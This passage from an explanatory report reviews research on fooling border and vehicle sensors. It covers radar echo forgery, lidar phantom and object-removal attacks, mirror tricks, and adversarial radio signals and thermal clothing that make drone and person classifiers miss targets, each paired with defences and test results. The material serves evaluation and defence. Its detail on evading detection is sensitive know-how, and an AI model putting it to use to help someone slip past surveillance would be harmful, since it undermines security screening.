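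Moon and colleagues had to prevent shuffling from degrading the radar's range measurements. Each segment covers only part of the bandwidth, so analysing the segments separately would make the range resolution coarser, by a factor of eight with eight segments. Joining the results in the order of transmission creates spurious peaks, because the phase jumps at every join. The radar can instead use the known transmission order to put the results back into their original sequence, which removes the jumps and restores the full resolution.

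In a simulation with two real objects and one forged signal, a conventional radar displayed three peaks and BlueFMCW displayed two. This protection fails if the width of the segments is a whole multiple of the radar's sampling rate, because the forged tone then appears at the same frequency whatever the order of the segments, and the radar still displays the false object. Evaluators should therefore test the chosen configuration and not assume that using BlueFMCW is enough.

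A forged signal also puts energy into the radar even when its segments are in the wrong order. Eight segments have 40,320 possible orders, but a random guess puts one segment in the right place on average, which leaves a peak with very roughly 1/64 of the power of a perfect forgery. A forger can often make up for this loss. By the power equations that Bazzi and colleagues use for reflected signals, a transmitter as strong as the radar, beside a person 100 m away, delivers about 125,000 times the power of that person's echo. This assumes that the person reflects like a one-square-metre target, a common rule of thumb. However, turning up the power also raises the noise across the whole display, so the attack starts to resemble jamming and becomes easier to notice.

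Moon and colleagues reported only simulations. Komissarov and Wool, and later Ordean and Garcia, criticized BlueFMCW and an earlier method with random sweeps for being tested only in simulation and for needing extra hardware. Ordean and Garcia still called on manufacturers to adopt frequency hopping urgently, because their attack depends on knowing the starting frequency.

### Phase, signal strength and direction

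A radar can also resist spoofing by adding a secret random phase to each sweep and subtracting it on reception. The attack by Komissarov and Wool sets the false speed by controlling how the phase changes between sweeps, which it cannot do reliably against this defence. They warn that the defence requires more complex circuitry and adds errors to an already noisy measurement. Ordean and Garcia doubt that it would do much against their own attack unless the radar also filtered the signal further. The simulated radar in Graff and Humphreys's study used a random phase code but repeated it in every frame, which let the attacker recover it; changing the code with each frame would prevent this.

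A radar can check signal strength for signs of a false echo without changing what it transmits. An echo from a given object becomes 16 times stronger when its distance halves, so a phantom that approaches at constant strength is suspicious. A forger who adjusts power to match the phantom's supposed distance would pass this test. Komissarov and Wool suggest also looking for a few weak echoes followed by many strong ones, because their attack stays silent for the first few sweeps of a frame. They concede that weather and fading can produce similar changes. Ordean and Garcia's attack would not leave that pattern, because it raises the noise throughout the frame, although they think a radar might notice the higher noise level.

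Direction is harder to fake from one place. A radar finds direction by comparing the signal's phase at several receiving antennas, so a phantom created by a single transmitter appears in the direction of that transmitter. The phantom can move nearer or farther along that line, but a person crossing the valley would also change direction. Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018), in *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar*, proposed using several radar beams to detect forgeries. Ordean and Garcia describe a defence of this kind, which its designers had tested only in software. The radar picks a narrow beam at random and rejects any signal that does not fit the beam it just sent.

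Some attackers can now imitate direction as well. Ordean and Garcia used two transmitting antennas to place phantoms at slightly different angles. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Zhou and Yan simulated an attack that puts a phantom at a chosen distance and angle, with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees. That angular error matters little for a car close ahead, but at 3 km it would displace a phantom sideways by 140 m. On a border where the terrain confines walkers to a path or a riverbed, the phantom could appear inside a cliff.

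*Who is in Control?* reports two defences that detect the paper's own attacks with very high accuracy. This is encouraging, but an adversary who knows the defence and adapts the attack to evade it is a harder test.

### What randomisation does not stop

A device that re-sends the radar's own signal doesn't need to predict its channel, segment order or random phase, because it returns the signal with the same hops and phase. The tone stays constant, so BlueFMCW treats it as a real echo. Re-sending the signal is an old military method, and researchers have built cheaper versions for FMCW radars. Ordean and Garcia describe one that worked at 5.8 GHz, outside the usual bands for car radar. In 2023, mmSpoof, from the University of California San Diego, deceived commercial car radars in realistic driving scenarios without prior information about them.

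A spoofing device that only delays the radar's signal cannot make a phantom target appear closer than itself, because it cannot return a signal before receiving it. Many low-cost devices shift the signal's frequency instead. The radar calculates range from beat frequency, so a shift in the right direction can make the phantom appear closer than the device.

The radar can expose this shift by using both rising and falling sweeps. Suppose a device at 3 km shifts the frequency by 300 kHz to make the example radar report a phantom at 3.3 km. On a falling sweep, the same shift puts the phantom at 2.7 km. A real, stationary object appears at 3 km on both. Motion also separates the two readings, but at 10 GHz a target would have to move at about 4.5 km per second to produce a gap that large. The device could reverse its shift to match each sweep, so the direction of each sweep should be random.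 Researchers have tested a defence of this type on signals from real 77 GHz radars, which is stronger evidence than simulation alone. The defence does not expose a device that only delays the signal.

UC San Diego's *Team Develops New Attacker Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety* suggests countering false echoes with cameras, lidar and a high-resolution radar that picks up the several reflections a real car returns. A phantom made from a single copy of the radar signal lacks these multiple reflections, though a more elaborate device could return several copies. Comparing the target with a camera image or with its own earlier movement adds evidence from outside the radar signal.

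Hopping is equally ineffective against a reflecting surface, which transmits no signal of its own. Researchers have used an array of reflectors to conceal people and robots from an ordinary commercial radar, indoors and outdoors. The concealment depended heavily on the radar's configuration, so operators can reduce the risk by testing their settings and avoiding the vulnerable ones.

mmGuard, a defence published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, appears to address this physical side of the problem. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites it under its full title, which describes a countermeasure against "physical adversarial attacks" on millimetre-wave radar sensing. That term usually covers objects and surfaces that mislead the software interpreting the echoes, including its classifier. A defence against them may do nothing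 about a transmitter that forges an ordinary echo, so a buyer would need separate test results for the two threats.

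## Laser barriers and lidar since 2015

If a laser barrier's receiver accepts any light of roughly the right colour and strength, an intruder with a second light source can break the real beam without setting off the alarm. Many barriers pulse the emitter at a set rate and filter out other light. This keeps sunlight from disturbing the receiver but does little against an intruder, who can measure the rate and copy it. A longer fixed pattern has the same flaw, because an intruder can record and replay it.

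A changing code removes that flaw. The emitter and receiver use a shared secret key to compute a new pattern for every short interval, much as a car's remote key sends a different code at each press. If each interval carries 20 unpredictable bits, a forger has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of guessing one interval correctly, and would have to guess many in a row to hide a person walking through the beam. Coding suits a barrier especially well because a barrier raises its alarm when the expected signal is missing. Overwhelming the code with extra light therefore sets off the alarm, which may wear out the operators but does not hide a crossing from the barrier.

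A correct code proves that the light came from the emitter, but not that it travelled in a straight line. If an adversary diverted the beam around the gap, the code would arrive intact. The detour would delay the light by about 3.3 nanoseconds per extra metre, which only a receiver with very precise timing could measure. Tamper sensing is a cheaper check, in which the barrier raises an alarm if the signal strength jumps, the housing shakes or someone opens it. Overlapping beams make the attack harder because the adversary has to deal with all of them at once.

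The designer also has to decide whether one broken beam or two should trigger the alarm. Suppose each of two beams misses 5% of crossings, and the misses are independent. If either beam can trigger the alarm, the barrier misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of crossings. If both beams have to break, birds and leaves cause fewer false alarms, but the barrier detects only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of crossings, and an adversary needs to defeat only one beam. Tall grass tends to break both beams together, so requiring two breaks would prevent few false alarms on a riverbank like those in Jammu.

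No independent test of a commercial laser barrier against deliberate deception appears to be public, and the Indian government's assurances about its river laser barriers are not independent evidence. Many more lidar tests are public because researchers can buy the sensors that car makers use.

### False points and false objects

A lidar, like the simplest barrier, cannot distinguish its own light from someone else's, yet driving software treated each lidar point as a real surface. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Petit and three colleagues added false points to a lidar's scan in 2015 by relaying its pulses from another location. As with delayed radar signals, the false points could appear only farther away than the attacker. In 2017 Shin and three colleagues overcame this limit by exploiting the lidar's fixed firing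 sequence. An attacker who knows when the next pulse is due can send light that arrives before an echo from the attacker's position would, so the false point appears closer than the attacker.

However, detection software does not register a few stray points as an object, because it looks for shapes learned from labelled scans. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reproduced Shin's attack on one lidar model and found that adding points blindly had limited effect. They then designed the false points to mislead the detector, combining a forged signal with an adversarial example. A year later, Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the detector works.

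The number of false points grew quickly. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) report in *ATLAS*, a test suite for lidar software, that Sun's group used 140 points, while an attack published in 2023 used up to 4,200 and made two early detectors report false objects in 51 to 98% of cases. These experiments refuted the belief that learned software would filter out forged data, though they were done at close range, against sensors that were standing still or moving alongside the attacker.

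### Hiding real objects

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022), presented at a 2023 security conference, showed that an attacker can hide an object from lidar by adding light. A forged pulse can displace the genuine return from the same direction, and if the false point lies implausibly close to the sensor, the lidar's own software discards it, leaving no point where the object stood. With the victim vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in removing 90% of an obstacle's points. It needed precise synchronisation with the scan, and the success rate measures missing points, not how often a detector would have overlooked the obstacle.

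Almost all of this research used one older lidar model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine popular models against three types of detector. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer lidars, which randomise their timing or code their pulses, effectively deterred attempts to create false objects, but a new attack hid real objects from old and new models alike. The attack floods the receiver with pulses so that the real echo is lost among them, which makes it closer to jamming than to spoofing. It needs no synchronisation and hid five parked or passing sedans, but it had little effect on lidars with coded pulses.

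*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes self-aiming roadside equipment that kept a laser on a lidar travelling at road speed. The remaining objection had been that nobody could do this. The paper also lists the distances and speeds used in earlier experiments, which were very different from those in real traffic.

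| Experiment | Aim | Greatest distance | Victim's top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit, 2015 | False points | 1 m | Stationary |
| Shin, 2017 | False points | 5 m | Stationary |
| Sun, 2020 | False objects | 5 m | Stationary |
| *You Can't See Me*, 2023 | Removal | 10 m | 5 km/h |
| *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, 2024 | Both | 10 m | Stationary |
| *On the Realism*, 2025 | Both | 110 m | 60 km/h |

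Against a vehicle at 60 km/h, the flood succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, which is its braking distance at that speed. A second version, which uses partial knowledge of the scan, also worked on lidars with coded pulses. It removed over 96% of the points in a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The trials assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. In a separate test, a vehicle running open-source driving software crashed into a mock car that the attack had hidden, but Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road.

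At 100 m, a 20-degree sector is about 35 m wide, enough to cover a group of people on foot. A lidar on a tower doesn't move, so an attacker would not need equipment to track it. But the attacker would have to keep a clear line to the sensor throughout the crossing, and software with a map of the terrain would detect that a strip of ground was missing from the lidar data.

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference rather than light. The interference coupled into the lidar's internal circuits even though such devices undergo strict compatibility testing. An evaluator who tests only with lasers would miss this attack.

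### Random timing and coded pulses

To place a false point, an attacker needs to know when the lidar will fire. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to one microsecond, forged pulses that keep to the old schedule scatter over 150 m of range and look like noise instead of a phantom object. Sato and colleagues consider synchronisation virtually impossible against such sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks that make a vehicle misjudge its own position, also describes random timing as an effective defence against injected points and notes that its own attack assumes a known scan pattern. Random timing does not stop an attacker from flooding the lidar with pulses, because some will arrive whenever it is receiving.

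With pulse coding, the lidar sends two pulses with a random gap between them and accepts only pairs of echoes with the same gap. A sparse flood of fake pulses rarely contains a matching pair, but a denser one contains many by chance, which is how the 2025 attack got past this check. A longer code would be harder to match, but it requires more pulses. Keeping each pulse at full strength increases the total laser power, which may endanger people's eyes, while dividing a fixed amount of power among more pulses shortens the lidar's range.

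Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second secret without adding a pulse. Their chip also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. If the lidar sends a pair with strengths of 5 to 3, both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same factor, so the echoes return at 5 to 3 from any distance. The receiver accepts a pair only if it passes both tests:

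|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ time tolerance

|measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ratio tolerance

Narrower tolerances reject more forged echoes, but also more genuine ones distorted by noise. The ratio is reliable only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light it receives, and a strong enough flood of light might prevent this.

In the experiment, a flood erased a pedestrian 40 m away. Every measurement failed without the defence, and 73% succeeded with it. Nonaka and colleagues did not test the complete defence in real time. They scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards. They tried one kind of attack and acknowledge that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defences.

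FMCW lidar, which compares the frequency of the light it emits with that of the echo, partly resists ordinary laser pulses by design. According to Nonaka and colleagues, its cost limits its use in cars. A border agency buys far fewer sensors than a car maker and might accept the price, but it should still test the lidar against spoofing, since researchers have found ways to spoof FMCW radar.

### Mirrors and the lidar's own light

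Random timing and coding don't protect against a mirror, because it returns the lidar's own pulses. Suppose a flat mirror 20 m from the sensor reflects the beam to a parked car 15 m from the mirror. The light travels 35 m each way, so the lidar places a copy of the car 35 m away in the direction of the mirror. Yahia and colleagues made a real vehicle brake for such a phantom with materials costing tens of dollars.

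*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) removes these phantoms using three physical clues. The phantom can appear only within the outline of the board as seen from the lidar. It also appears behind the board, where no direct beam could have gone because the board is opaque. Finally, the light strikes the mirror twice, so a board that reflects 80% of the light returns 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of what the car would otherwise have sent back. MirrorGuard considers dimness only for structures seen through a suspected mirror, because asphalt and shadowed surfaces are dim too.

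On nine recordings of Yahia's attack, the software removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of the other 22.9 million points untouched. It needs no training and takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor. It works only on flat, stationary boards that are large and bright enough to stand out, and only if the phantom stays in view for several scans. Bouferroum and colleagues excluded curved or moving mirrors, bad weather and the use of mirrors to hide objects. A border tower has a further advantage because the board itself would be a new object in a familiar scene.

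### Impossible shadows and densities

Software can also look for false points after the scan, without any change to the sensor. A real object blocks the beams behind it and leaves a patch of ground with no points. For an object of height H at distance d, and a lidar at height h above flat ground, the length of this shadow is:

shadow = H × d / (h − H)

A person 1.7 m tall, standing 50 m from a lidar on a 10 m tower, casts a shadow of about 10 m. If the lidar still measures the ground in that patch, the person is probably a phantom. Conversely, a shadow with nothing in front of it suggests that someone has hidden an object. *You Can't See Me* found that existing defences did not stop its removal attack, so it proposed one check for such false shadows and another based on the horizontal angles of the points. The tower's height helps because, from a car roof 2 m above the road, the same person's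 shadow would be 283 m long, beyond the range of most lidars.

Point density provides a separate test for fake objects. A lidar that measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and vertically puts about 28 points on a person at 50 m but only seven at 100 m, because doubling the distance halves the number of points in each direction. A human shape with 60 points at 100 m therefore can't be real. The test weakens with distance, since seven points form hardly any shape to check, and it fails if the attacker replays points recorded from a real object at the right distance. Fog and tall grass also reduce the number of points and break up shadows, so the thresholds have to allow for them.

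Nonaka and colleagues point out that while such checks can expose an attack, none can restore an echo that the attack has replaced. An operator would learn that something was wrong in one sector, but not whether anyone was walking through it.

### Recovering a scene from the raw waveform

Before a lidar reports a point, it records the full waveform, which is how the incoming light rises and falls over time. It then keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. When an attacker floods the sensor with light, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the full waveform still contains the weaker real echo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full waveform to rebuild the scene.

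They argue that once the lidar has reduced the waveform to a point cloud, nobody can statistically distinguish jammed points from real ones, and show that two standard noise filters fail to restore any object. The claim holds better for individual points than for the cloud as a whole. In their illustration, points on real surfaces have neighbours within 5 cm, while almost none in the jammed area do. They also cite a detector that detects such attacks at least 90% of the time at cruising speed. Software can therefore often detect that a lidar is being jammed, even if the point cloud no longer contains what the jamming hid.

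The reconstruction relies on modern lidars measuring in several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor when it arrives, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver, whereas real echoes differ because each beam hits something different. Subtracting the average pattern recovered less than half of the points and left many attack pulses behind. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a neural network to label each moment of the waveform as background, real echo or attack. They erase the parts labelled as attack and take the strongest remaining peak.

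In simulated attacks, the network placed 83 to 90% of points within 0.5 m of their true position, compared with about 3% without a defence. When the lidar measured in only one direction at a time, the network still recovered 68% of points on one dataset, but a standard detector failed almost completely to detect objects, with an accuracy score of under 1, compared with 70 without an attack.

Yoshida and colleagues then attacked a production-ready lidar that could output its waveforms. The network, trained only on simulated data, recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. A lidar on a tower would also be stationary, but the vehicles in the test were at most 59 m away, and people are harder to recover. At that lidar's resolution of 0.47 degrees, a person at 50 m would return only about five points.

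The study did not analyse how often the network detects nonexistent objects while driving, which matters for a system already troubled by false alarms. It also assumes that an attacker cannot send different patterns to different receivers, since this would take several beams about a millimetre wide, aimed at a moving sensor from perhaps 100 m. A sensor on a tower does not move, but such precision would remain very difficult. The more immediate obstacle for a buyer is that most lidars discard the waveform, and Yoshida and colleagues urge manufacturers to provide access to it. Independent confirmation would also help, because researchers at Keio University in Japan took part in the 2024 and 2025 attacks and in both the coding and the waveform defences.

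### Nine detectors under emulated attack

The attacks above were mostly tested on older detection software. ATLAS tests nine detectors, including recent ones, on over 460,000 point clouds. These are twelve altered versions of the same 195 drives, each about 20 seconds long, so only about 38,000 scans are distinct. Zhang and colleagues simulated the attacks without firing lasers, by inserting recorded vehicles into the scans or deleting points from a sector at removal rates measured in the 2025 road tests.

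False vehicles fooled the detectors in 7 to 54% of cases, and removal succeeded in 50 to 100%. Detectors that did better on unaltered data usually resisted removal better but accepted more phantoms, as four of the nine show:

| Detector | Scans used | Score on unaltered data | Phantoms accepted, hardest setting | Vehicles missed, 60-degree sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
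| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept the phantoms because of a common training method. Developers paste recorded vehicles into other scans to give the software more examples, often without regard to what the vehicles would block, and the software may learn to accept objects that appear this way. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all the phantoms, since most detectors scored at least a fifth of them above 0.7 out of 1. A detector that also used camera images accepted 37% of them in the hardest setting, so adding a second sensor does not help unless the software checks one against the other.

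Combining several scans gave limited protection. Against a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans, a removal attack succeeded about 47% of the time when only the newest scan was altered and about 90% when all four were. When only the three older scans were altered, success dropped to about 15%, so the detector was relying mainly on the latest scan. Border software has more time and can weigh a longer history.

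ATLAS did not test random timing, pulse coding, shadow checks or waveform recovery. Its phantoms have realistic densities and block the points behind them, so simple shadow and density checks would probably miss many of them. Zhang and colleagues tried only one defence, a memory of which areas should be occupied. It reduced successful removals in a 60-degree sector from 87% to 82%, but made the detector accept more phantoms in five of six settings.

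The benchmark's scoring also differs from what a border agency needs. It counts a vehicle as missed unless the detector's box closely matches the vehicle's true outline, whereas a badly placed box around a person on foot would still trigger an alarm. The benchmark's targets are all vehicles, and its phantoms appear mostly within 20 m of the car at their closest. Zhang and colleagues say tests with physical spoofing equipment still have to confirm their ranking of the detectors.

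## Inputs crafted against the classifier since 2019

Adversarial examples target the classifier, whereas forged echoes and laser pulses target the measurement. In 2019 Thys and two colleagues printed a pattern on a sheet of paper that stopped a person detector from recognising whoever held it. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), later work on visible-light patterns has concentrated on making them look more natural and work against more detectors. Researchers have since tried the same idea on radar, radio and thermal classifiers, as they did with lidar.

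### How software tells a drone from a bird

Small drones and birds both fly low and slowly, which makes them hard for radar to tell apart, as Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats*, point out. Micro-Doppler helps because rotors move much faster than wings. The frequency shift from any moving part is:

shift = 2 × speed towards the radar / wavelength

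At a wavelength of 3 cm, a rotor tip moving at 100 m per second shifts the frequency of a radar echo by up to 6,700 Hz, while a wing moving at 5 m per second shifts it by only about 330 Hz. *Micro-UAV Detection and Classification from RF Fingerprints Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2019) likewise places wing flapping in a much lower frequency band than propeller rotation. Software plots these frequencies against time as a spectrogram, and a neural network learns from labelled examples which spectrograms show drones. It can learn to tell a person's stride from a cow's in the same way. Such networks now dominate radar classification of drones, according to *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods that also calls their resistance to deception an open problem.

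Many RF drone detectors also use spectrograms, which they make from the drone's radio signals. Each type of drone transmits bursts of a typical width and length, which appear as blocks in the spectrogram. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) cites accuracies above 95% for such networks. A thermal detector learns the outlines of people, vehicles and animals in heat images, and the system ignores any object whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold.

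### Why a small change can outweigh a larger one

Real networks use thousands or millions of inputs, but two are enough to show the weakness. Suppose a classifier rates each flying object from 0 to 10 for the width of its micro-Doppler band and for the steadiness of its flight, and then calculates:

score = 3 × width + 4 × steadiness − 35

A positive score means drone and a negative one means bird. A drone with a width of 6 and a steadiness of 5 scores 18 + 20 − 35 = 3. On a graph of the two features, all points with a score of zero lie on a straight line, the decision boundary. The drone's distance from that line is its score divided by the combined size of the two weights:

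distance = 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 3 / 5 = 0.6

An adversary who moves the point 0.6 units straight towards the line, by lowering width by 0.36 and steadiness by 0.48, brings the score down to zero. Moving it any further makes the classifier label the drone a bird. But a change of 2 units parallel to the line, which raises width by 1.6 and lowers steadiness by 1.2, leaves the score at 3. A change of 1.2 units in a random direction, twice as large as the crafted one, gets the drone labelled a bird only one time in three.

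The advantage of a crafted change over random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear classifier with n inputs, random noise typically moves the score about 1/√n as far as a crafted change of the same overall size. A spectrogram of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs, so a crafted change moves the score roughly a thousand times as far. Neural networks are nonlinear but often respond almost linearly to small changes in an input. A supplier's tests with rain, static or poor light are therefore weak evidence of how the classifier will respond to an adversary.

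### Movement signatures in radar

Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, used 1,752 FMCW radar recordings of people doing six activities, including walking, falling and picking up an object. They trained two networks of different design on half of the recordings and tested them on another quarter. The networks labelled 86% and 89% of the test recordings correctly. When the researchers added a slight change crafted for each recording, both networks got every one wrong.

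Those changes relied on full knowledge of the network under attack. Changes crafted on one network and applied to the other did less damage but still reduced accuracy to about 40%. However, both networks were trained on the same recordings, which makes such transfer easier, and an adversary at a border would rarely have the supplier's training data.

The networks also made mistakes without an adversary. Shifting a recording in time by at most a fraction of a second reduced accuracy to 76% and 77% in the worst case. When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted the frequencies of a person picking something up, as if the whole body were moving, both networks classified the movement as walking with high confidence. They relied more on overall speed than on limb motion to recognise walking. This could matter at a border, because a person walking across the radar's view has almost no speed towards or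 away from it.

The study involved people, not drones or animals, and the researchers altered the spectrograms in software. A radar adversary has to produce the alteration with a real movement or transmission, which is harder because the pixels are not independent. Each radar sample in the study contributed to four neighbouring columns of the spectrogram, so no movement or transmission could change one column without changing the next. Some of the successful alterations may not correspond to any possible radar signal.

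### Drone signals over the air

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, avoided that problem by designing a signal that a transmitter could actually send. The signal was meant to make a detector miss one type of drone while still reporting others. They tested it on five image detectors they had trained on spectrograms from four types of drone.

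In software tests where the attacker had full knowledge of each detector, the attack reduced average precision for the main target drone from at least 0.90 to between 0.00 and 0.08. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its reports are right, and 1 is perfect. The crafted signal had a tenth of the drone signal's power, and random noise made almost no difference. When the attacker had no example of the detector's design, average precision fell only to between 0.33 and 0.64. Gazit and colleagues describe the results for the other three drones as typically similar, but average precision stayed at 0.8 or higher in four of those 15 combinations of drone and detector.

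They then transmitted the signal in an office, with the drone 3, 5 or 7 m from the receiver:

| Distance | Signals missed without attack | Signals missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% |

The five detectors each missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals during the attack and at most 14.7% without it. This is strong evidence that a crafted radio signal can survive transmission, reception and conversion into a spectrogram.

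Gazit and colleagues limit their claim to an office, fixed distances and drones that were switched on but not flying, so their results are much weaker evidence about a drone crossing a border. The target drone also stayed on one channel. The attackers did not have the exact detectors, but they had trained stand-ins of all five designs on similar recordings, and the over-the-air trials did not include an unknown design. The published trials also did not include random noise sent over the air, so the evidence that crafting the signal mattered more than its power comes from the software tests. The attack also requires an extra transmission, which a defender can look for.

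### People in thermal images

Thermal cameras do not record colour, so a printed colour pattern does not work against them. For *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore made clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but misleads a thermal detector. Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from a camera, wearing this clothing, an ordinary coat or a coat with a random thermal pattern. The researchers labelled 6,000 images by hand and counted how often the detector missed the wearer.

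| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Random pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Crafted pattern | 80% | 77% |

Clothing with a random pattern also caused some misses, though far fewer than the crafted pattern, so unusual thermal clothing has some effect by itself. The crafted clothing also worked on a hillside, by a river and in fog, with a miss rate of around 75%. Its success fell by about 20 percentage points when the wearer crossed their arms. The pattern faded on days above 30 °C because its temperature was close to that of the body. Success fell to between 19% and 50% against six detectors for which Zhu and colleagues had not designed the clothing. A version designed against several detectors at once did better, at 57 to 68%.

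Success also dropped quickly beyond 8 m, but this limit depends on how many pixels the person fills. A tower camera with 50 times the magnification would show a person at 400 m as large as this camera showed one at 8 m, though haze and shimmering air would blur the pattern. Evaluators should therefore report the person's size in pixels along with the distance.

These figures are for single images, but an intruder has to stay hidden throughout a crossing. If a detector misses a person in 80% of images, and the misses are independent, it will miss that person in ten images in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10). An alarm that needs one detection in ten images would therefore catch the person about 89% of the time. Requiring three detections prevents many false alarms, but the alarm would then catch the person only about 32% of the time. In practice the misses are not independent, since a person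 who keeps the same posture and direction may stay hidden from one frame to the next.

### The dispute over practical importance

People who take the threat seriously can cite the over-the-air radio result and a growing number of trials with printed patterns. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle and describes the effect as relatively stable. In its demonstrations, the detector completely missed people wearing the patterns.

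In other physical tests, the effect was more limited. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove toward a person holding a printed pattern, starting 20 m away, and the detector began to miss the person continuously only when the car was less than 4 m away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that the effect weakened as the camera moved away and tended to be erratic. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 patterns and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light.

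Viewing angle also matters, particularly for a camera on a pole or tower that sees people from all sides. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, tested patterns around a full circle at 3 m. Against two older detectors, the patterns worked from most directions, but their success rate fell almost to zero in a few sectors behind the wearer. For comparison, the study also tested a natural-looking pattern from earlier work, and detectors still found 73 to 89% of people as they stood, walked, ran or sneaked.

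Patterns designed against older detectors can also fail against newer ones. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven recent models, including five that combine vision with language, on photographs of people wearing shirts designed against older detectors. The shirts had no effect on any of the models, each of which found at least 95% of the wearers. But when they crafted a new pattern for each model, failure rates ranged from 9% to 78%. They counted only images in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch, so the failures were not just due to the patch covering the body. They added the patterns digitally, and printed versions might be less effective.

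Liang and colleagues also distinguished missing boxes from misplaced ones. Three of the vision-language models nearly always drew a box somewhere, even when the attack succeeded. A misplaced box could mislead a car's steering, but at a border it might still alert an agent, who would then see the person. But the researchers had asked for exactly one box in pictures that each contained one person. A border camera mostly watches empty ground, where a model that always draws a box would raise constant false alarms.

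Signal processing also makes radar harder to attack. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* that timing drift, phase changes and noise can ruin changes crafted to fool a classifier, and that matched filtering, which compares an echo with the transmitted signal, constrains those changes further. Their own crafted changes survived in simulation, but they left tests on radio hardware to future work.

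The sceptics are more convincing about an intruder who buys a patterned jacket and hopes it works on an unknown tower than about an organised adversary who knows which detector the supplier started from, can practise on a copy and can choose the direction of approach. Thermal patterns remain hard to control outdoors, where edges blur and temperatures drift. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes surfaces whose infrared emission can change on demand, so evaluators should not assume that a thermal pattern will stay fixed.

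### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on crafted inputs with their correct labels. This method, called adversarial training, first finds the most harmful permitted change to each training example and then minimises the average error on the changed examples, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on the original ones.

In the two-feature example, the designer might want the drone to keep its label under any change of less than 1 unit. Replacing the constant −35 with −33 raises the drone's score to 5 and its distance from the boundary to 1. But a bird with a width of 6 and a steadiness of 4, which used to score −1, now scores +1 and triggers a false alarm. Training can also change the weights, which may reduce false alarms, but when birds and drones produce similar readings, the designer must always compromise between resisting manipulation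 and avoiding false alarms.

Czerkawski and colleagues measured the compromise on their two radar networks. They also tried a different input that records how often each speed recurs but discards the exact timing.

| Input and training | Ordinary accuracy, two networks | Accuracy on crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, ordinary training | 86%, 89% | 0%, 0% |
| Spectrogram, adversarial training | 79%, 84% | 20%, 40% |
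| Recurring speeds, ordinary training | 88%, 85% | 58%, 27% |
| Recurring speeds, adversarial training | 87%, 87% | 81%, 80% |

The attacker in these tests had full access to the retrained networks, so the gains did not depend on secrecy. With spectrograms, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points and still left most crafted inputs misclassified. Replacing spectrograms with the other type of input helped more and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. The comparison between the two input types is inexact because changes of the same size in each correspond to different changes in the radar signal.

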